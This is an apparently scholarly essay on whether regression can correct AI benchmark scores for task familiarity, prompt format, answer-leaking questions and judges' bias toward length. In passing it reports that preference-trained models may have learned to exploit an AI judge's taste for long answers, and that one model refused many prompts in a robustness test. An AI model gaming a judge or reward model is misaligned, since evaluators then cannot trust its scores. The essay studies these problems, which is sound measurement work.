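The moth study used the ten most common species at one site from 2013 to 2018. Shankar and colleagues left the moon's brightness out of the correction so they could use it as a check. Both methods weakened the correlation between counts and moonlight, and half-sibling regression brought it closer to zero than the three-quarter version did for five of the eight species in their table. For the moth *Hypoprepia fucosa*, the correlation went from −0.15 to −0.01 with half-sibling regression and to −0.04 with the three-quarter version. But half-sibling regression kept only 80 per cent of the standard deviation of that moth's counts, while the three-quarter version kept 90 per cent.

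To test whether the lost variation was real, they fitted a seasonal curve to one year of corrected counts and used it to predict counts on moonless nights in another year. The three-quarter version predicted better than the raw counts. Half-sibling regression removed the moonlight most thoroughly but predicted worse than no correction, so thoroughness would have been the wrong basis for choosing a method. The three-quarter version even predicted better than a model that included the moon's calculated brightness, perhaps because that calculation ignores clouds.

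Treating moonlight as a counting error seems mostly right. *Artificial light and biting flies* describes evidence that the moon's phase affects catches in light traps but not in sticky traps, and that mosquitoes fly more at full moon. *The rising moon promotes mate finding in moths* reports, from only 58 flights, that males were more likely to reach a caged female within eight minutes when the moon was up, but that is a change in behaviour, not in the number of moths.

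The assumption about common causes is more doubtful, because X contained only the day of the year. If an unusually warm spring increases the actual numbers of many species, their residuals will rise together and the method will subtract the increase. Shankar and colleagues found that the species' residuals generally correlated more with one another than with moonlight, and they list unmeasured causes as one possible reason.

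Moonlight probably keeps away a proportion of the moths, not a fixed number. *Sibling Regression for Generalized Linear Models* (Shankar and Sheldon, 2021) therefore drops the method's requirement that disturbances be additive, and puts the disturbance inside a statistical model for counts. On the moonless nights, this version reduced squared prediction error by 9 per cent relative to the raw counts, compared with 4 per cent for the original. A benchmark score is also a count, of correct answers, so this version should suit it better than an additive one. However, this version still requires the disturbance to be independent of both X and the true numbers.

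### Release date in place of season

For AI models, the release date looks like a natural counterpart to the season, since newer models do better on almost everything. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more for this reason. In Krakauer's data, a straight line through time explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation in each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted this trend, the correlations between benchmarks still averaged 0.71, and the main component's share of the variation fell only from 90 to 77 per cent.

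Even among models released in the same month, a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Its developer may have had more computing power or better data, or may have trained it more on test-like questions. Three-quarter sibling regression with the release date as X would subtract all these differences as if they were nuisances. The method requires an X that accounts for all the ability that benchmarks share, and the release date clearly does not.

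### When adjustment hurts

Even with a better X, the correction can fail, because the nuisance may depend on X. Shankar and colleagues leave that case to future work, but it is the normal case for AI, since the same training produces both capability and task familiarity.

Let Y = Q + N, where Q is capability and N is the number of points that task familiarity adds to the score. Both have an average of zero, a variance of 1 and a correlation of r with each other, and all relationships are linear. To give the correction its best chance, suppose the evaluator can measure N exactly. More familiar models are also more capable, so E[Q|N] = rN. The regression therefore predicts a score of (1 + r)N, and the residual is

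Q̂ = Q + N − (1 + r)N = Q − rN

The variance of this residual and its covariance with Q are both 1 − r², so its correlation with Q is √(1 − r²). The raw score has variance 2 + 2r and covariance 1 + r with Q, so their correlation is √((1 + r)/2).

| Correlation r between capability and familiarity | Raw score's correlation with capability | Residual's correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
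| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Adjustment helps a great deal when r is small, makes no difference at 0.5, and hurts above that. The threshold also depends on how much the nuisance varies. Adjustment starts to hurt at about 0.37 if familiarity has half the standard deviation of capability, and at about 0.59 if it has twice the standard deviation. Subtracting a small nuisance is therefore riskier, because the raw score was already fairly good.

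If two models are equally capable but one has 1 point more familiarity, the raw score puts the more familiar model 1 point ahead. At r = 0.6, the residual puts it 0.6 points behind. This error is smaller, and the residual also has the lower mean squared error, at 0.36 against 1 for the raw score. But across all models, the raw score's errors mostly exaggerate real differences in capability, because familiarity tends to be high where capability is high, while the residual's errors shrink those differences and sometimes reverse them. For ranking models, the score's correlation with capability is what matters, so a theorem about mean squared error, like the first one above, does not guarantee a better ranking.

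Other correction methods have this problem too. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that any method that removes all correlation between a neural network's predictions and a covariate changes what the network estimates. The predictions can at best capture the part of the inputs' effect that the covariate does not predict. In the example, that part is Q − rN.

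### A shared training budget

Now suppose that the correlation comes from a training budget T, which raises both capability and familiarity:

Q = aT + u

N = aT + v

Here u is the part of capability that the budget does not explain, perhaps because some developers design better models, and v is the part of familiarity that the budget does not explain, perhaps because some developers include more exercises that resemble the test. T, u and v are independent, T has a variance of 1, and a² = 0.6. Then u and v each have a variance of 0.4, and the correlation between Q and N is 0.6, as in the fourth row of the table. Schölkopf and colleagues draw a similar diagram, in which time influences both stars. They remark that the problem would be even harder if time also influenced the noise, as the budget influences familiarity here.

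An evaluator who knows the budgets may want to adjust for those as well. The regression on N and T predicts N + aT, which leaves only the residual u. The correlation between u and capability is √0.4, or 0.63, which is lower than the correlation after adjusting for familiarity alone. The residual measures whether a developer got more capability than others with the same budget, which may be worth knowing, but it does not measure the capability due to the budget itself.

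The three-quarter estimator takes T as the common cause and N as the sibling. It adds back what the budget alone predicts, E[Y|T] = 2aT, and so gives

Q̂ = Q + N − (N + aT) + 2aT = Q + aT

| Estimate | What it equals | Correlation with capability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Q + N | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Residual from N | Q − 0.6N | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Residual from N and T | u | 0.63 | 0.60 |
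| Three-quarter estimator | Q + aT | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The three-quarter estimator ranks models best of the four. It subtracts only v, the familiarity that the budget does not explain, so it compares models with equal budgets perfectly. But each estimate still includes the average familiarity for the model's budget, which favours heavily trained models. Suppose one model has a capability of 0.5 and a budget one standard deviation below average, and another has a capability of 0 and a budget one standard deviation above. Since a is about 0.77, their estimates are −0.27 and 0.77, so the less capable model ranks higher.

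The theorems' first assumption still holds with the budget, because u and v are independent and so capability and familiarity are independent at a given T. But the budget breaks the first theorem's other assumption, since the average score at a given T is 2aT while the average capability is aT. It also breaks the second theorem's requirement that N be independent of the common cause. If that theorem applied, recovery would be perfect because the evaluator knows N exactly, but the actual error is 0.60.

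The high correlation of 0.96 also depends on familiarity and capability both rising with the budget. If larger budgets came with less familiarity, so that N = −aT + v, the same estimator would leave only u. All these numbers, including the arbitrary value of 0.6, illustrate the algebra and are not estimates for real models.

The evaluator in this example could do better still by regressing Y on N and T and subtracting only the contribution of N. The coefficient on N is exactly 1, so this recovers Q completely. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* recommends this approach, which uses the covariate as a control when estimating the effect of interest, instead of removing everything that correlates with it. But it requires a direct measure of familiarity. If that measure contained an independent error with the same variance as v, the coefficient would fall to 0.5 and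 the corrected score's correlation with capability would fall from 1 to 0.93. The evaluator would also have to know every cause that capability and familiarity share. Without T in the regression, the coefficient on N rises to 1.6, and the corrected score is Q − 0.6N again.

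## Can prompt wording, format and flawed test items be adjusted away?

Prompts are easier to deal with than task familiarity, because the evaluator, not the developer, chooses their wording and layout.

### Assigning formats at random

Suppose several models answer the same questions in several prompt formats. The score of model m on question i in format f is

Y = μ + A(m) + B(i) + C(f) + D(m,f) + ε

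Here μ is the overall average. A(m) is the model effect, how far model m is above or below that average, and B(i) is the item effect, which is positive for easy questions. C(f) is the format effect, the number of points format f adds for the average model. D(m,f) is the model-by-format interaction, the extra points format f adds for model m in particular. ε is noise.

An evaluator who collects published scores can estimate C only by comparing scores that different developers obtained in different formats. The estimate assumes that the models in each format are equally capable on average, which is doubtful because developers can report whichever format their model scores best in. If the evaluator instead assigns each model's format at random, the format cannot depend on capability, so E[Q|format] = E[Q]. The astronomers had to use physics to argue for the same independence. In a small experiment,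 the better models may still get the easier format more often by chance, but this imbalance shrinks as the number of draws grows.

A crossed design, in which every model answers every question in every format, removes even the imbalance that arises by chance. It also lets the evaluator estimate D, which is impossible if each model answers in only one format. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for such experiments, gives every question its own baseline in the regression, so that a format does not look bad just because it was used with harder questions.

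Full crossing is expensive. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so trying 100 prompt templates takes 1.4 million answers from each model. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, fill in most of that grid by statistics. Their method, PromptEval, repeatedly picks a template with the fewest answers so far and then a question with the fewest, breaking ties at random. It then fits

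P(correct) = σ(θ_f − bᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

θ_f measures how well the model does with template f, and bᵢ is the difficulty of question i. The method can also predict θ_f from features of the template, such as whether it contains colons or dashes, so that similar templates inform one another. It estimates the spread of a model's accuracy over all 100 templates for about the cost of testing two of them in full. Polo and colleagues fit the equation to each model separately, which allows a template to help one model and hurt another. But they assume that a template which helps a model does so equally on every question, on the scale inside σ.

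### A ranking that depends on the format

Assigning formats at random, or testing every model in every format, gives a sound estimate of C, but subtracting C may achieve little. Suppose model A scores 80 in one format and 60 in another, while model B scores 70 in both.

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Format average | 75 | 65 | 70 |
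| Model A, adjusted | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Model B, adjusted | 65 | 75 | 70 |

Format 1 raises scores by 5 points on average, and format 2 lowers them by 5. After the adjustment, A still leads by 10 points in format 1 and trails by 10 in format 2, because the adjustment shifts both models' scores within a format by the same amount. It is useful for comparing scores from different formats, but it never changes a ranking within a format.

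The remaining interaction is 5 points in A's favour in format 1 and 5 against it in format 2. The evaluator can subtract that too, which leaves both models at 70, their average over the two formats. But the tie depends on giving the formats equal weight, and the evaluator cannot determine the right weights from the scores. A wins by 75 to 70 if three quarters of real prompts look like format 1, and loses by 65 to 70 if three quarters look like format 2.

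*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) found, among 15 small open models, that adding worked examples to the prompt can reverse which of two models scores higher. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Li and Ni tested each model with four wordings of the instructions combined with four orders of the answer options, once with no worked examples and once with two. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed by 16.6 points with them. The average over both settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Across four benchmarks, 16 of 270 pairs of models reversed, and averaging gave a single winner for 15 of the 16.

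All but one of these reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5 to 67.7 per cent when the prompt put two examples in the same block of text as the question. When Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation, its accuracy with examples rose from 67 to 89 per cent. The interaction, though large, therefore came mostly from one model's low accuracy with one prompt layout.

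Smaller changes of format, such as punctuation, matter less, at least for averages over many subjects. In Polo and colleagues' data on MMLU, Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first of 15 models with every template. But within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically about 10 points. Neuhof and Benjamini reanalysed these data in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) and found that the overall ranking would hardly change with a new sample of prompts. The ranking was much less certain for a new sample of subjects, where three different models could plausibly hold fourth place.

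Prompt wording and format also affect the scores of the newer models in these studies. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that frontier models respond to prompt changes in much the same way as smaller ones. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by about 2 per cent, and the variation in scores is large enough to reorder leaderboards. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3 and 88.7 per cent on hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply when they had to follow a prescribed format.

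*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of competition mathematics problems more drastically, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent, while the scores of open-weight models fell far more. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting to standard formatting. But some of the changes also require the model to decode the text before it can start on the mathematics. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52 per cent, and the model refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A regression would record those refusals as a format effect, although they are weak evidence about mathematical ability.

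Faulty marking can also look like a format effect. According to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), much of the sensitivity in earlier studies arose because the marking software missed correct answers in an unexpected form. Scores varied much less when another model graded the answers or when researchers wrote better extraction rules. The remedy in such cases is to fix the marking. Faulty marking cannot explain the reversals that Li and Ni found, because they compared the probabilities a model gave to the option letters rather than extracting answers from its text.

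### Which formats should count?

Training creates much of the interaction. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on several templates for each dataset instead of one. The gap between the best and worst templates narrowed for every model, and the first few extra templates brought most of the benefit. The best template was the same across models on only about 30 per cent of datasets. Training also shapes the effect of multiple-choice format, since this format favours newer models over older ones. So even when the evaluator assigns formats at random, D partly reflects how each developer trained its model.

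The evaluator therefore has to decide which formats belong in the comparison. Li and Ni propose averaging over a feature of the prompt if it is not named in the reported result and one version could stand in for another, as with the order of the answer options. If the feature is named, as in "two-shot accuracy", they propose reporting each setting separately. They want evaluators to decide this before seeing the data, and to keep settings separate when in doubt. In their simulations of models with stable rankings, separate analysis gave the right verdict for 89.5 per cent of pairs, and pooling did so for nearly all. But in simulations with reversals, pooling produced a false overall winner for 64.6 per cent of the reversed pairs, and separate analysis never did.

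Some rewordings should not count as versions of the same prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI models as graders of language learners, points out that a paraphrase that adds a marking criterion is a different instrument. The distinction is harder to draw in reasoning tests. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reshuffling the premises of a spatial puzzle changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. The rewriting includes converses, such as changing "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A". Recognizing that both sentences describe the same arrangement is arguably part of spatial reasoning, but an evaluator who subtracts the loss as a format effect assumes that it is a separate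 skill.

Once the set of formats is settled, the evaluator can work out how many to use. The tutorial relies on generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores into the parts that come from each term of an equation like the one above. C shifts every model equally, so it affects absolute scores but not rankings, while D affects both. If D has a standard deviation of 4 points, the gap between two models in one randomly chosen format differs from their average gap over all formats by about √2 × 4 = 5.7 points. Averaging over 16 randomly chosen formats reduces this difference to 1.4 points, but adding questions does not reduce it.

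All the models must also be tested on the same formats. Li and Ni compared each model with itself, scoring it once on half of its 16 combinations of wording and option order and once on the other half. Such a comparison has no real winner, but the pooled method produced one in 18.7 per cent of cases and the separate method in 3.6 per cent.

Results can also be summarised by statistics other than the average. Polo and colleagues suggest the median score across prompt templates for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for a user without that experience. The 95th percentile is close to capability defined as performance with the best prompt.

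### Twenty wordings of one question

The wording of the questions themselves is harder to randomise, because a benchmark normally supplies only one version of each. Jo and Wilson tested how much wording matters with seven open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks, including finding a rhyme, spotting sarcasm and judging whether an argument is valid. For each question, they drew 20 of about 150 hand-checked rephrasings.

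On a single question, performance under one phrasing typically differed from the average over all phrasings by 10 to 50 points, depending on the model and task. Some of this is chance, because the models' answers were sampled with considerable randomness, and a model that guessed would show some spread even if wording had no effect. Whole-task scores are better evidence of wording's effect, because much of the chance variation averages out. The original wording gave a whole-task score up to 15 points above or below the average over rephrasings.

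The direction of the deviation also varied between models. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's performance and overstated that of two other models, so no single correction for that wording would suit all models. On a test of causal judgement, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter version with the original wording but lower across the rephrasings. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the deviations were 0 to 8 points on one task and somewhat larger on the science test GPQA.

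Averaging a model's scores over rephrasings of a prompt recovers its capability only if the effects of the rephrasings average to zero. Jo and Wilson state this assumption and acknowledge that nobody can observe the true distribution of natural phrasings. If every available phrasing lowers a model's score by 5 points, the average will be 5 points too low no matter how many phrasings the evaluator adds. Jo and Wilson still regard a wider set of phrasings as a useful check on whether a conclusion depends on one way of asking.

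Prompt format can also affect how much a model's score appears to drop when problems are reworded. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that varies school arithmetic problems, for example by changing names and numbers, and lower scores on the variants had suggested that models do not really understand the mathematics. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison with a simpler prompt. The drop remained statistically significant for only two models, phi-2 and gemma-2b, and phi-2's was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Gemma-2b's score still fell from 21.0 to 10.9 per cent. The other models may still have had a drop, but the result indicates that the original prompt contributed to the lower scores.

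### Longer prompts and harder tasks

Prompt length is easy to measure, but long questions often describe harder problems, so a regression on length also removes the effect of that difficulty. Suppose models A and B both answer 80 per cent of 100-word questions correctly, but A answers 70 per cent of 500-word questions correctly and B only 50. If the evaluator fits a length effect for each model and adjusts both scores to 100 words, the models tie at 80 per cent, which hides A's advantage on harder problems.

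The evaluator can measure the effect of length alone by adding 400 words of irrelevant text to a random selection of the short questions. The problems stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the added text. Suppose A falls from 80 to 78 per cent and B from 80 to 77. Length then accounts for 2 of the 10 points that A lost on the long questions and 3 of the 30 that B lost. If the evaluator adds back only these amounts, the scores on long questions become 72 and 53, and A keeps 19 points of its 20-point lead. This correction assumes that irrelevant words make a question harder by the same amount as relevant ones, which may not be true, because irrelevant text can also mislead.

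An average can hide that effect. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares GPT-5-mini's answers to the same puzzles with and without distracting statements. The distractions turned 14.8 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and 14.6 per cent from wrong to right, so overall accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes may be variation between runs, which the evaluator could measure by asking the original questions twice. The added text would have caused the rest, and a regression on average scores would miss them.

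Length can also make a task harder without requiring more ability. If a model gets a simple addition right 95 per cent of the time, it gets ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) call this property volume and treat it as extraneous to ability, although a user who needs all ten sums may consider it part of ability.

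### Measuring what a question demands

Adjusting for volume without removing other difficulty requires a model that includes both. Ordinary item response theory estimates one difficulty for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so the estimate depends on the models and prompts that the evaluator happened to use. On ARC-Easy, Li and Ni found that the difficulties measured with a single prompt had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 would mean that another prompt gave the same result. An alternative is to predict difficulty from features of the question:

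P(correct) = σ(θ − bᵢ), with bᵢ = g₁dᵢ₁ + g₂dᵢ₂ + …

θ is the model's ability, each d is a measured feature of question i, and each g is the weight that regression gives to that feature. Suppose θ is 2, each level of reasoning adds 1 to the difficulty, and each level of volume adds 0.5. A question at level 2 on both has a difficulty of 3, and the model answers it correctly with probability σ(−1), or 27 per cent. With the volume set to zero, the difficulty is 2 and the probability rises to 50 per cent. The demand for reasoning stays in the model, so the adjustment does not remove it.

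Zhou and colleagues supply features of this kind. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate a question's demands from 0 to 5 or more, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover volume and atypicality, or how unusual a question is. Common questions are more likely to resemble something in the training data. A separate measure, unguessability, rates how much a question's format, such as multiple choice, allows lucky guesses.

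They tested 15 models and plotted each one's success against the level of each demand to profile its abilities. The demand ratings also predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the text alone, especially on unfamiliar tasks. This is good evidence that the ratings describe something real about the questions, but it isn't enough to justify using them to adjust scores. If unusual questions also tend to require harder reasoning, and the rubric rates reasoning imperfectly, the weight on atypicality will include some of the effect of reasoning difficulty. Contamination also differs between models, so a single weight for all of them would undercorrect the most contaminated model and overcorrect the least contaminated.

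### Questions that give away their answers

Some questions contain clues to the answer that have nothing to do with the ability tested. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, searched for such clues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, metaphor and spatial reasoning. They trained simple logistic regressions to predict the correct answer from 13 sets of features, nearly all based on single words and word pairs in the question. These regressions could not follow an argument, so any success on questions kept out of training had to come from surface patterns.

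Because the benchmarks have different numbers of answer options, Pacchiardi and colleagues report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It exceeded 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two of them, the legal test Corporate Lobbying and the spatial reasoning test SpaceNLI. A kappa of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy of 80 per cent with two options and chance accuracy of 50 per cent, and to 73 per cent with three equally likely options.

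Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared how 44 language models did on the questions the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions it got right. The evidence was weaker or absent for the other seven model families, but most of those had only two models in the study. They call the results inconclusive, because the questions the classifier got right may simply be easier.

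An evaluator could use this predictability as an item covariate, by giving each question a clue strength sᵢ, equal to the classifier's probability for the correct answer minus the chance level:

P(correct) = σ(θₘ − bᵢ + hₘsᵢ)

hₘ measures how much model m benefits from the clues, and the corrected score is the one the equation predicts at sᵢ = 0. The choice of zero matters. Suppose model A answers 90 per cent of the predictable questions correctly and 60 per cent of the others, while model B scores 80 and 70 per cent. If 70 per cent of the questions are predictable, A leads overall by 81 to 77. B leads on the questions that the classifier got wrong, but these are not free of clues. On many of them the clues point to a wrong answer, which penalises a model that follows them. If clues mislead as strongly as they help, the neutral score is halfway between the two groups, and both models get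 75.

This correction fails if A is better at the predictable questions for a legitimate reason. Those questions might concern a branch of law that A knows well, and hₐ would then measure knowledge. The equation also cannot detect a shortcut that all models use equally. Each question has its own difficulty bᵢ, so a benefit shared by all models only makes the question look easier. The classifier finds only the clues it has features for, so a question with sᵢ = 0 may contain others.

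Rewriting the questions gives better evidence than any of these regressions. Researchers found that the language model BERT did well on a test of argument comprehension partly because the word "not" tended to mark the correct answer. When they rewrote the questions so that such words no longer indicated the answer, the models they tested became much less accurate.

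## Can answer length be regressed out of a preference score?

Many chatbot benchmarks have no answer key. A judge, either a person or another AI model, compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a model's score depends on how often its answers win. Judges tend to pick the longer answer. Evaluators can't assign answer length at random, as they can with prompt format, because the length comes from the model they are testing.

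Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to remove the effect of length by regression. The models they tested are long out of date, but their correction is still a clear example of the method. AlpacaEval sends 805 requests to the model under test and to a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers by estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. AlpacaEval's developers had randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because human raters showed a similar preference for long answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that AI developers could exploit the judge's preference much further than they probably could have exploited people's.

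### Setting the length term to zero

The correction is meant to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues model the judge's preference for model m over baseline b on request x as

P(m preferred) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φₘ tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ)

As before, σ turns a number into a probability. The first two terms, θₘ − θ_b, measure how much better model m is than the baseline in general. ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φₘ is the weight on length. Because tanh levels off, each additional paragraph counts for less. The last term accounts for requests that are harder or easier for the baseline, and γₓ is the difficulty of request x.

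After fitting the equation, they delete the length term, which is the same as setting ΔL to zero, and average the new predictions over all requests:

Adjusted win rate = 100 × average of σ(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ)

Suppose that for one request the model and request terms add up to −0.5, φₘ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.26), or 56 per cent. Without the length term it is σ(−0.5), or 38 per cent. As with the raw score, a model compared with itself gets exactly 50 per cent, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 38 per cent into 62 per cent.

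Giving the model its own term in the regression is safer than subtracting everything that length predicts, which would remove some capability if capable models also write longer answers. Dubois and colleagues fit θₘ, φₘ and ψₘ separately for each model, so φₘ depends on whether that model's longer answers win more often than its shorter ones. Separate fits also mean that adding a model does not change the scores already on the leaderboard.

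### What the correction changed

To see how easily a developer could manipulate the score, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers.

| Model and win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), adjusted | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
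| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50.0 with standard answers because it is the baseline. The correction shrank the range of its scores across the three prompts from 41 points to 10. The remaining 10 points may reflect a real difference in quality rather than a failure of the correction, since a model that has to be brief may leave out something useful.

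The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were about 28 per cent longer than the baseline's, fell 8 places. Open models trained on preference judgements lost the most, which may be because they had learned to exploit the judge, as suspected, or because the training had taught them to give more useful detail.

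Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers to their own questions. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data to estimate how much a result varies by chance, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

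### Length as a path from model to preference

Length is a mediator here, because the choice of model affects it and it affects the judge. The adjusted win rate is therefore an estimate of a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing a cause while holding a mediator at a chosen value:

CDE(l) = E[Y | do(m, l)] − E[Y | do(b, l)]

Y is the judge's preference, and do(m, l) means setting the model to m and the answer's length to l, rather than observing a case where they have those values. The controlled direct effect compares models with length held fixed, which suits someone who thinks that a preference for length should not count. A company that wants to know which assistant its customers would prefer needs the total effect, which lets each model write as much as it normally does.

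Estimating a controlled direct effect requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator, here answer length, and the outcome, the preference score. Randomising the choice of model would not guarantee this, because length could still vary with other features of the answer, such as useful detail, which makes an answer both longer and better.

Suppose that judges award 1 point for every 100 words of useful detail, plus half a point for every 100 words of any kind. Across a model's answers, the amounts of detail and padding vary equally and independently. An extra 100 words then contains 50 words of detail on average, which earn half a point, so the regression estimates a length effect of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point per 100 words, twice the true bias.

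| What a model adds to its answers | Raw gain | Gain without the bias | Gain after regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words of useful detail | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 words of padding | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A competing model that writes briefly but earns 0.7 points for accuracy should lose to the detailed model, 0.7 to 1. After the regression, it wins 0.7 to 0.5.

The question the correction is supposed to answer is also somewhat ambiguous. One can cut a 600-word answer to 400 words by removing repetition, removing examples or stopping mid-sentence. These cuts affect the judge differently, and the equation does not specify which one to assume.

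### Do judges like length or information?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length sways judges mainly because longer answers contain more information. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass depends on length, and they measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is once one knows the request.

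To separate the two parts, Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4's normal answers with altered versions. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50 per cent. Long answers full of unrelated details also lost. When they asked only for more or less detail, the detailed answers won most often and the concise ones least. A prompt that asked for relevant, logical and detailed answers raised GPT-4's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 50 to 70 per cent.

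If this account is right, the length term includes much of the value of information, so removing it penalises informative models. The experiments show that GPT-4 does not reward every kind of length. They are weaker evidence that it rewards useful information, because entropy measures unpredictability, and irrelevant facts can be as unpredictable as relevant ones. A judge may also reject an answer pasted three times simply because it looks broken.

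Hu and colleagues still correct for length, but by matching. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a baseline answer in the same length range. On this test, preference training still improved the Tülu 2 models, though by less than the original AlpacaEval had suggested. Matching replaces the regression's prediction with real comparisons. But when a model's answers are long because they contain more information, matching compares them with longer and more informative baseline answers, so it also removes some of the credit for detail.

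*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates padding from completeness more directly. It uses 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts, and 25 pairs in which the shorter answer is a full answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. Three of the four AI judges tended to prefer the padded answers, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the originals, at −0.12. All four picked the complete answer over the truncated one in at least 88 per cent of cases. So for most of these judges, a length coefficient estimated from ordinary answers mixes a bias towards padding with a preference for completeness. Because the judges differ, a coefficient estimated for one may also be wrong for another.

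### Corrections inside reward models

Developers train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot. If the reward model favors longer answers, the chatbot can learn to produce them. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores by estimating the average reward at each length from answers of similar length and subtracting it. The result is a residual like the astronomers', and it relies on a similar assumption, that the true difference in quality between answers of any two lengths averages zero. This would be false if longer answers tended to be better because they included useful detail.

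The method nevertheless raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points on RewardBench, which tests whether they pick the better of two answers. Individual changes ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9. Because RewardBench labels the better answer in each pair, this is decent evidence that the method removed more bias than quality on that test. Training chatbots with the corrected rewards also improved their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. This is weaker evidence because it uses one length correction to evaluate another.

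In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) try to separate length from useful detail. They generate pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and other pairs with different content but similar lengths, and train the reward model on both. They report less length bias and a chatbot that writes more concise and focused answers.

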